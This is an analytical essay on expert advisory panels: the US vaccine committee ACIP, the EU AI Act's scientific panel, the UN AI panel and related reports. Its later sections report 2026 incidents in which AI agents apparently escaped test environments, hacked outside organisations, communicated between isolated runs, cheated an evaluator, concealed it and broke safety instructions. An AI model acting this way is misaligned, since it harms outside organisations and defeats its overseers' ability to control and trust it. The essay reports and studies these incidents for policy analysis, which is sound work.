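Barron's question about harm is difficult for the plaintiffs. Murphy had already suspended the committee's votes and the new schedule, so the members could do no further damage until they voted again, and the plaintiffs could challenge those votes too. The finding that the committee as a whole lacked balance is another problem, because Kennedy could in principle correct it by adding members with other views, without removing anyone. The finding that individual members were unqualified is a stronger reason to remove them. The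 plaintiffs can also argue that stopping an unqualified committee from voting is safer than suing after each vote, because doctors and parents may act on a recommendation before a court can suspend it.

The First Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If it lifts the order, the blocked members could return or Kennedy could appoint others. If it leaves the order in place, he will still have to find enough acceptable members for the committee to meet.

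### A committee that cannot meet

The ruling did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members, so ACIP no longer had enough members to hold a valid vote. By the October hearing, the CDC had cancelled two meetings and seemed likely to cancel a third. That autumn, former CDC director Walensky told a medical conference that no vaccine policies were moving forward, according to IDSA Reporter.

The court order only partly explains the standstill. It blocks 13 named people but doesn't forbid Kennedy from appointing others, and the Congressional Research Service says the department can still issue recommendations without violating it. After the first ruling, the government understandably fears that a court would block new members, but Kennedy could reduce that risk by choosing people with recognised expertise in vaccines. In November the department was still accepting nominations, with a deadline of 31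 December.

The flu vaccine that the FDA approved in August 2026, after a unanimous vote by its own advisers, was among the first affected. By 25 September the CDC had made no recommendation on it. Stobbe (2026), in *CDC vaccine recommendations are at a standstill*, called this a break with longstanding practice. Doctors can prescribe the vaccine, but without a recommendation they lack the usual federal guidance on who should get it, and private insurers do not have the usual duty to cover it.

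Poorer children depend especially on the committee. While officials sort out the rules, families that rely on Vaccines for Children may have to wait for a vaccine that wealthier families can already buy. CIDRAP's *CDC inaction delays COVID shots for low-income children* reported on one such delay in September.

Walensky also listed decisions that nobody was making, including whether to recommend an extra, early dose of measles vaccine for babies during the current outbreak. Others concerned seasonal vaccines against respiratory diseases and gaps in research, such as whether people over 75 need another RSV vaccination.

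The standstill has also held back Kennedy's own programme. His department can't use the reduced schedule, and Stobbe found less public discussion of whether good evidence supports giving children fewer vaccines. By default, vaccines already on the schedule mostly stay there, while new ones wait for a recommendation.

This is unusually direct evidence of what a regulator does without its advisers, although other things changed at the same time. The CDC's political leaders were sceptical of vaccines and might have delayed a flu vaccine recommendation even with a working committee. The evidence is stronger for Vaccines for Children, because the law gives ACIP a specific role in deciding what the programme covers.

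### Substitutes and other routes

States and medical societies began issuing their own recommendations before the court case was decided. By September 2025 some had broken with federal advice, ending about three decades of largely unified national policy, according to Healthbeat. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that many paediatricians no longer felt they could send families to the CDC for reliable information, so some produced their own. State legislators also considered many vaccine bills in 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Over 400 state vaccine bills, 9 new laws, 2 fed charters*.

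These substitutes can advise doctors on what the evidence supports, but a medical society can't add a vaccine to a federal programme. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called the societies' guidance "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one" and said the societies lacked the resources to replace a properly staffed ACIP. With separate recommendations, the advice a family gets, and possibly its coverage, can depend on where it lives.

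The government has meanwhile looked for other ways to change the schedule. In May 2026 President Trump ordered the CDC and ACIP to review the January version and take steps to update the recommendations for children. An order in August called for spacing childhood vaccinations over separate visits, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). The committee in that title is the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, not ACIP, and it had not met since 2024. Kennedy's department also asked the public whether to replace the current categories of recommendation and whether to give more weight to individual autonomy and religious freedom.

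The department has also rewritten ACIP's charter. The 2026 version allows members from a wider range of fields, puts more emphasis on vaccine safety and requires the committee to consider other ways of preventing disease. A spokeswoman said it would improve "transparency, accountability, and efficiency". Richard Hughes, a lawyer for the paediatricians, called it an attempt "to make things look better on paper". Safety and alternatives to vaccination are reasonable things to study, and a committee could benefit from more varied expertise. But the change may also make it easier to defend appointees with little experience of vaccines, the weakness Murphy identified in Kennedy's first choices.

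### Why a powerful panel is worth controlling

ACIP's advice was effective because it had legal force, which also gave Kennedy a reason to take control of the committee. When the FDA disagreed with its advisers about aducanumab, it could approve the drug anyway and leave the committee in place. A health secretary who wants fewer routine vaccinations has more to gain from choosing ACIP's members, because insurers, states and the children's programme act on its recommendations.

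Governments also shut down panels with little legal force, so power is not the only thing that puts advisers at risk. But a government can ignore a weak panel or let it lapse. Kennedy instead kept ACIP and chose its new members, which suggests he considered its approval useful.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. Kennedy changed the Covid recommendations in May 2025 and most of the childhood schedule in January 2026 without a committee vote, so he evidently did not think he always needed one. Murphy suspended the January schedule after only ten weeks, but he suspended the committee's votes at the same time. The case therefore does not prove that a vote from a hand-picked panel is safer in court than no vote.

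The law also protected the committee's composition more than it protected individual members. Kennedy could dismiss 17 experts in a day, and the court intervened only over his choice of replacements. It did so nine months later, after the new committee had voted at three meetings.

A weaker legal role would have made ACIP less attractive to control but its advice easier to ignore. It would also have limited the damage from the standstill. The biosecurity board can go two years without meeting while laboratories continue under the existing rules, but without a working ACIP, a new vaccine with strong evidence behind it may be on sale and still not reach the children who depend on the federal programme.

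## The EU's scientific panel on AI

The EU's 2024 AI Act lets its scientific advisers raise a danger without waiting for officials to ask, which the American biosecurity board cannot do. The scientific panel can send the regulator a formal warning about a particular AI model, and can also ask the regulator to demand information from the model's developer. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026. The next month, news outlets reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from tests. By early December the panel had contributed questions for two companies, but no formal warning had become public.

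### The panel and the AI Office

The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Makers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Commission's examples, quoted by Fortune (2026), include loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. A company does not need the AI Office's approval before it releases a model, so the model stays on the market unless the Commission acts.

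The European Commission's press release of 1 June, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), announced the panel's two-year appointment. The panel's members advise the AI Office and national authorities on systemic risks and on how to classify and test models. The panel is one of three advisory bodies under the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The others are the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Advisory Forum, whose members come from industry, universities and civil society.

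The rules allow the panel at most 60 members. Most members work at universities, and the rest at organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. They include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. The European Commission must appoint one to three nationals of each EU country, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if qualified people apply. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries, and 49 members on the Commission's list do. The quota might exclude a stronger candidate from the United States or Britain, where many AI researchers work. But every EU country now has a national on the panel, which may make governments more willing to accept its advice.

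### Sending a warning

A qualified alert is a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model. Any panel member can start preparing one at any time. The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 90*, requires only a "reason to suspect" that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk, in which case its maker has extra duties. The panel must describe the facts, give its reasons and name a contact at the company.

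The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members, 31 of the 60, to vote for an alert before the panel sends it to the AI Office through a secure system. The office then has two weeks from the day the alert is complete to process it and decide whether to act. If the office asks for more information, the alert is not complete until the panel supplies it, so the decision can come more than two weeks after the panel first sends the alert.

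If the AI Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board. It can then use three powers:

- **Demand information.** The Commission can require the company to hand over documents and answer questions.
- **Evaluate the model.** The AI Office can test a model when a company's answers are not enough to judge whether it is obeying the law. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a qualified alert, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*.
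- **Request measures.** The Commission can tell a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* sets out. It can fine a company that does not do so.

Three panel members advise the Commission on whichever measures it chooses, so the panel keeps a role after the alert.

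The AI Office can also close the alert without acting on it, and the regulation does not require it to explain why or to tell the AI Board. The list of documents that officials must publish about the panel's work includes opinions and recommendations that contain no trade secrets or other sensitive material, but it does not mention alerts by name. A majority of the panel could therefore warn of a serious risk without the public hearing about it. Keeping some alerts secret makes sense, because a detailed description of a model's weaknesses could help someone exploit them. But the AI Office could privately give the panel its reasons for closing an alert without creating that risk.

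The Commission can investigate a company without an alert, since it can use all three powers on its own initiative. An alert is therefore much weaker than a vote of the American vaccine committee, which the children's vaccine programme needs before it can cover a new vaccine. The main practical effect of an alert is to make the AI Office decide within a short time, which could matter if officials were reluctant to confront a company or had not noticed the problem.

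### Asking for evidence

Companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, so the panel may need their documents to judge a risk. The panel cannot demand these documents itself, but Article 91 of the AI Act lets it ask the Commission to request them when it needs the information for one of its tasks.

A rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, makes the request for information after at least a third of the panel (20 members) has authorised it. The rapporteur must explain why the task would be impossible without the information and show that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to assess the request, again counted from the day it is complete, and must consider the company's trade secrets. If the Office finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, it must give the panel its reasons. It must also report regularly to the AI Board on the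 requests and its decisions. The panel is thus better protected when officials refuse to seek information than when they refuse to act on a warning.

When a request for information succeeds, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, may see the company's answers, and only for a limited time. The AI Office can refuse them access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality. These limits protect companies from leaks, but they also make an alert harder to pass, because the 31 members who must vote for it may have to rely on what three colleagues can tell them.

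The rules allow any panel member to begin an alert, but only a rapporteur appointed by officials can request a company's documents. A member who suspects a problem but has not been appointed would probably have to rely on public information or persuade officials to appoint a rapporteur.

### What the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had told the Commission before they told the public. An official said the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally", according to a report carried by Euronext. A UN panel has written a brief on these incidents.

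The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. According to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

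Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) describes the Commission's requests as covering both copyright and security. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked the 30 or more companies about copyright, but had put security questions only to some developers of the most advanced models. The figure of 30 is therefore a poor measure of how widely the AI Office was investigating dangerous behaviour by AI models.

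On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, attended a special meeting of the panel. The members discussed the incidents, whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. Within days, Virkkunen confirmed in an interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

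The AI Office also put more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn. The panel contributed questions after the special meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the news outlet Rapporteur, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

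The companies have to answer the Commission's requests for information. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, the information it wants, the deadline and the possible fines. Lawyers may reply for a company, but the company remains responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete. According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not answering.

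The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to companies that intentionally or negligently break the Act's main rules and to those that intentionally or negligently give the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have a strong reason to answer carefully, even if they believe that the Act does not cover the incidents themselves.

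### How much did the panel add?

Officials had mentioned a formal follow-up in July, and they sent the first requests more than six weeks before the special meeting, so the panel did not cause the AI Office to start asking questions. If the panel had an effect, it was on the content of the later questions. The table compares the subjects that officials and journalists have described.

| Subject | First requests, August | Later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
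|---|---|---|
| Containment and security | Protection against theft of the model; whether models run in environments they cannot escape | Every breach of containment; changes to security since |
| Risk assessment | The legal duties of companies whose models pose systemic risk | Changes made after the incidents |
| Effect on the EU | None reported | Whether the incidents affected the EU |
| Outside testing | Testers' access to models, and what companies do with safety advice from outside | None reported |
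| Monitoring | How companies monitor the use of released models | Whether new models are becoming harder to monitor |

The AI Office would probably have asked most of the later questions without advice, since any competent investigator would ask after a break-in how often it happened, who was affected and what the company has changed. The panel is more likely to have influenced the question about models that are harder to monitor. That question concerns a technical trend that goes beyond the two incidents, and the panel had discussed the subject on 9 October.

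Even this is weak evidence, because monitoring was already on the agenda of a meeting that Virkkunen attended. The AI Office may have wanted to ask about monitoring anyway and used the meeting to find out how. The Commission's account does not separate the panel's questions from those of its own staff. Comparing the AI Office's draft with the final requests would give much stronger evidence.

The panel seems to have contributed informally, without using either of its formal powers. The Commission has not announced a qualified alert, and its account of the panel's November meeting mentions neither an alert nor a request backed by a third of the members. This does not completely rule out an alert, since the rules do not clearly require officials to publish one.

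The panel had understandable reasons not to send an alert about OpenAI or Anthropic. The AI Office was already investigating both companies, so an alert might have given it little new information. The panel was also new. It first met in person on 23 November, when its members were still deciding what to prioritise in areas such as cyber risk, biological and chemical risk, and loss of control. Informal help may also have been quicker than a vote. But officials can ignore informal suggestions without giving reasons or reporting to the AI Board.

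If the panel had voted for an alert, it might still have given the AI Office a stronger basis for testing the models immediately. When the Office is checking whether a company complies with the Act, it can evaluate a model only if the company's information is insufficient, so it has to ask questions first. It does not have to wait for answers when it is investigating a systemic risk, and the Act specifically mentions a qualified alert as a reason for such an investigation.

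### Who controls the panel?

The Commission has more control over the panel than one might expect for an independent body. It selects the members, decides whether to renew them after two years, and appoints the chair and vice-chair. The panel recommends candidates for those two posts, and it nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The AI Office, which receives the panel's advice, also provides the panel's secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

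The secretariat handles conflicts of interest and proposes the panel's rules of procedure, which the panel cannot adopt without the secretariat's agreement. The Commission chooses which members work on a task, after consulting the chair. It pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested, but the regulation provides no fee for work that members start themselves, such as preparing an alert that officials do not want.

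Members have some protection from dismissal. The regulation lets officials dismiss those who break the rules on independence or confidentiality, but it does not list unwelcome advice as a ground. Members are therefore much more secure than the American vaccine advisers, whom the health secretary could remove in a day. But this protection lasts only until their term ends, and the Commission could replace the whole panel in 2028 without accusing any member of breaking the rules.

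The confidentiality rules could also make it harder for members to complain in public, because they are not allowed to reveal confidential information they acquire through the panel. They could still say they disagreed with the AI Office, but they might be unable to explain why if the evidence came from a company. A company or an official could then dismiss the complaint as vague.

During their term, panel members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any other interest that someone might reasonably think compromises them, including relevant facts about close family, and keep the declaration up to date. The Commission publishes the declarations with the members' biographies, so outsiders can check them.

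The rule is less clear about people whose employers test models for AI companies. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the panel, co-founded Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. Such organisations need access to companies' unreleased models, and a critical alert could put that access at risk. The regulation bars contracts between a member and an AI provider but does not expressly mention contracts held by the member's employer. Such a tie belongs in the member's declaration of interests, and the Commission can consider it when assigning tasks. However, the rule on assignments does not settle whether the member should vote on an alert about the employer's client.

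Excluding all such people would deprive the panel of valuable knowledge. Few organisations have tested the most advanced models before release, and their staff know things about these models that a university researcher may not. Letting them advise but keeping them out of decisions about companies their employers work with would be more sensible. The rule applies only during a member's term, so it does not exclude former employees of AI companies, such as Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024. Former employees may retain some loyalty to a company, but they also know how it makes decisions about safety.

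Members can have a similar tie to the Commission, which may hire experts from the panel to evaluate models on its behalf. The regulation partly addresses this. Before hiring an expert, the Commission must consider whether the job would affect their impartiality in any current panel work, and if so, it must give that panel work to someone else. But the Commission makes this judgement itself, even though it is hiring the expert. An expert who hopes for more evaluation work might be reluctant to criticise how the AI Office has handled an alert.

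### Questions, but no penalties yet

By early December 2026, enforcement had not gone beyond requests for information. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the two companies' replies.

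In an open letter described by Uuk, three campaign and research groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the Act. They want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also object that the strictest duties depend on what companies say about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims such as test results and computing power.

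In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) makes the related criticism that companies still partly decide for themselves what counts as safe, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing. The AI Office can obtain a company's results without seeing these choices, and two companies' results may be hard to compare. Martino Lena wants a public classification that would make the choices visible. The panel could help, because one of its main tasks is to advise on test methods.

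The Commission has not directly answered the demand for speed, but it has said that it is still assessing the replies. Virkkunen has also defended sending formal requests to only some companies, telling Euractiv in August that others did not need one because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

The complaint that the Commission is slow is not yet very strong. It sent its first questions three weeks after its powers began, and a formal investigation in January would come about five months after that date. EU officials have taken more than 14 months on average just to draft a decision on a dangerous chemical. Before fining a company, the Commission must give it the preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine, so a hurried case could fail there and weaken later ones.

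The AI Act gives the AI Office two-week limits for handling the panel's alerts and requests, but it sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. A company can keep selling its models during the investigation, and newer models may have replaced them by the time the Commission reaches a decision.

The Act may not cover the incidents at all, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the law applies to models that escape from a testing environment. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the exemption covers testing. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

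Each side has a reasonable argument. The exemption would mean little if the AI Office could investigate any experiment that went wrong. But the organisations the agents hacked were not part of the research, and an exemption that covered harm to outsiders would leave a large gap in a law about systemic risk. The panel cannot settle this, because it is a legal question, but it could advise on the facts, such as whether the same weaknesses exist in models the companies already sell in Europe, for which the research exemption would be much harder to invoke.

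## Expert reports on AI addressed to governments

The EU's scientific panel can send a formal warning to a regulator with the power to act on it. Since 2024, three other groups of experts have written for governments about the risks of AI: the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report, a United Nations panel and a working group in California. None of them can send such a warning. Only the California group's work was soon followed by a law, which the state passed about three months after the group finished its report.

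### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began at the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there agreed to support a shared review of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio. About 30 countries and several international organisations nominate advisers, but the writers decide the report's content. The AI Safety Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, hosted the secretariat for the interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024).

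That edition came out in May 2024. The first full report followed in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. Two short updates came out in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report, and a second full edition followed in February 2026.

The report does not recommend policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can accept the same account of the evidence. But this also means no government can visibly follow or reject the report.

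It is hard to find a law or regulation that a government wrote because of the report. Its influence is easier to see in how other experts describe the problem. The 2025 edition used the term "evidence dilemma" for policymakers' choice between acting early on limited evidence and waiting for better evidence that may arrive too late. The UN panel used the same term in 2026. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) also uses it, and cites the report's findings on gaps in the evidence. In the paper's example, researchers may know that a model can help with certain hacking tasks but be unable to estimate how many more cyberattacks will follow. The paper suggests that governments focus less on predicting each harm and more on limiting how far it can spread.

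The report can also give early warning. At a meeting with ministers and officials in February 2026, Bengio called the rise of autonomous agents a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). He described agents that run for long periods, have passwords and internet access, and interact with one another. Five months later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Bengio had described the danger well, but no government was required to respond to his warning.

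The same few people also advise several bodies, which makes the report's influence hard to isolate. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU's panel and helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. If these bodies reach similar conclusions, that may partly reflect his views.

### Forty experts and two votes against

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments. The resolution passed by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. When Secretary-General António Guterres opened the call for candidates, he told the United Nations that the panel would be "the world's early-warning system and evidence engine". He chose 40 of more than 2,600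 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The consensus ended when the United States demanded a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members for three years from 12 February 2026. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, citing that member's links to Russian state institutions. Britain voted in favour but urged the members to agree on and publish rules for weighing evidence and settling disagreements.

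Daily Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* notes that American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China. The United States was one of the two countries that voted against it. The lopsided vote overstates the panel's support, because the United States is the government best placed to act on the panel's findings. By the panel's own figures, the country has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent.

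### The July report and the September brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. In the report, the panel (2026) describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which is much the same rule that the International AI Safety Report follows. The panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, that most countries don't have the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that it had little evidence on which existing rules work in practice. The resolution bars the panel from considering military AI.

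The report was meant to inform the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The meeting opened with a presentation of the report, and delegates shared the concern, raised in the report, that AI was improving faster than methods for managing its risks, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended. But GDN Online noted that organisers did not intend the Dialogue to produce a treaty, and the meeting ended with a summary by its co-chairs.

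The panel can also issue short "thematic briefs" between its annual reports. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents*, the first of these, was published on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's disclosure. It describes how, between May and July, agents in training and tests at OpenAI got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. The panel relied on the companies' disclosures and on an investigation by METR, a research group that tests AI models.

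The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions for it: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together in a real system that summer. The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic security, and its more serious one was that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

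The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or make recommendations, so a government could do nothing without contradicting it. The panel did describe practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, that governments might adapt.

### What governments did next

The UN Security Council discussed AI two days after the brief came out. France had called the meeting and invited Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He also called for governments to license the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). The panel's mandate prevents it from proposing a licence, but Bengio, its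 co-chair, could propose one himself. His proposal gave governments something definite to accept or refuse, though they may mistake his opinion for the panel's.

The governments disagreed about international rules for AI. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report that France wanted countries to write rules together within the UN, while Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes the American position as a rejection of international controls.

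On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres called on governments to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight within a year. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council to use the panel and the Dialogue "to build effective cooperation" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

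Guterres's call is weak evidence that the panel can persuade people who were not already convinced. His list resembles the practices in the September brief, and he presented the panel as part of the process for reaching agreement. But he had championed the panel from the start, and he had asked for globally harmonised rules in July, before the brief. The break-in at Hugging Face would also have given him a reason to speak even if no panel had studied it.

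Guterres looks unlikely to succeed. The AFP report in The Express Tribune called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) had described the same rivalry in July. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so a successor who has not yet been named will have to pursue the November 2027 deadline. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the panel's next annual report will be ready before then, for a second Dialogue in May 2027.

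### Too independent to be heard?

Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks the UN's AI panel needs a better balance between independence and political legitimacy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that too much government involvement makes scientists less credible, while complete isolation from governments makes their findings irrelevant to policymakers.

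He draws a comparison with the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, where governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. A government that has approved a summary will find it harder to dismiss later. But each round of the climate panel's reports takes six or seven years, and approval has become more difficult as climate change has become more political.

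The AI panel works without such approval. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding it, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. The two sides could not agree, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not define the panel's procedures. Governments also wanted to limit the UN bureaucracy's influence over the panel, and did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat with staff from two other UN agencies, but the panel states that its findings need no UN approval.

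Oweke is right that governments have little stake in the panel's conclusions. But greater involvement would probably not have won over the United States, which objected to any UN work on the subject. An approval process would have given every government, including the United States, a chance to weaken the text. The panel could not have assessed the Hugging Face break-in within two months if 193 governments had needed to agree on the wording. The panel's speed may be worth more than formal approval when the technology changes this quickly.

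Independence from companies is a separate problem. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that the panel had not explained how it secures or demonstrates its independence. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. These complaints would have been easier to judge if the panel had published procedures, as Britain had asked in February.

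### A definition without people

Other critics object to how the panel describes AI. Its July report defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and that infer from inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions and decisions. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares this with earlier definitions. The 2019 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, referred to "human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD dropped in 2023. The EU's AI Act still describes a system "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which implies a designer. The UN panel's definition mentions neither objectives nor design.

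Salvaggio fears that governments will copy this language and lose sight of the companies that make the choices. The wording did change, but the practical effect may be small. A definition in a scientific report has no legal force, and legislators can assign responsibility in other parts of a law. The AI Act also omits "human-defined", yet it places duties on companies and lets the Commission fine them. Salvaggio also quotes a passage in which the panel blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions".

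Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a similar objection to the September brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because it gave them a fixed goal and removed the legitimate ways of reaching it, which made harmful shortcuts the logical result. They see the break-in as a failure of security and oversight for which a company should be liable, and argue that the panel was wrong to treat it as a puzzle about the model's behaviour. They also criticise language that suggests human motives, such as a claim that agents "willingly" gave up a reward for the good of the group.

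The panel had partly anticipated this, explaining that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, which followed from "deliberate corporate choices". It also discussed legal liability, but noted that courts would struggle with questions such as what counts as reasonable care. Both explanations can be true, since a company can be responsible for a model's unintended behaviour, just as a chemical maker can be responsible for a side effect it failed to look for. But the emphasis affects what governments do. Concern about a model's goals favours research on training methods, while concern about negligence favours lawsuits and inspections, which governments already know how to use.

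### California's veto and its working group

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used an exceptional amount of computing power. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

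Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. The same day, he announced that he had asked leading experts to help the state develop workable safeguards. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill, led the resulting working group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on the state's supreme court.

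The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. It drew on the International AI Safety Report, which may therefore have influenced a law indirectly. The members recommended principles for legislation but took no position on any particular bill. They wanted the state to "trust but verify", with companies disclosing more and outsiders able to check what they disclose. One of their examples was the tobacco industry, which kept evidence of harm from the public for decades.

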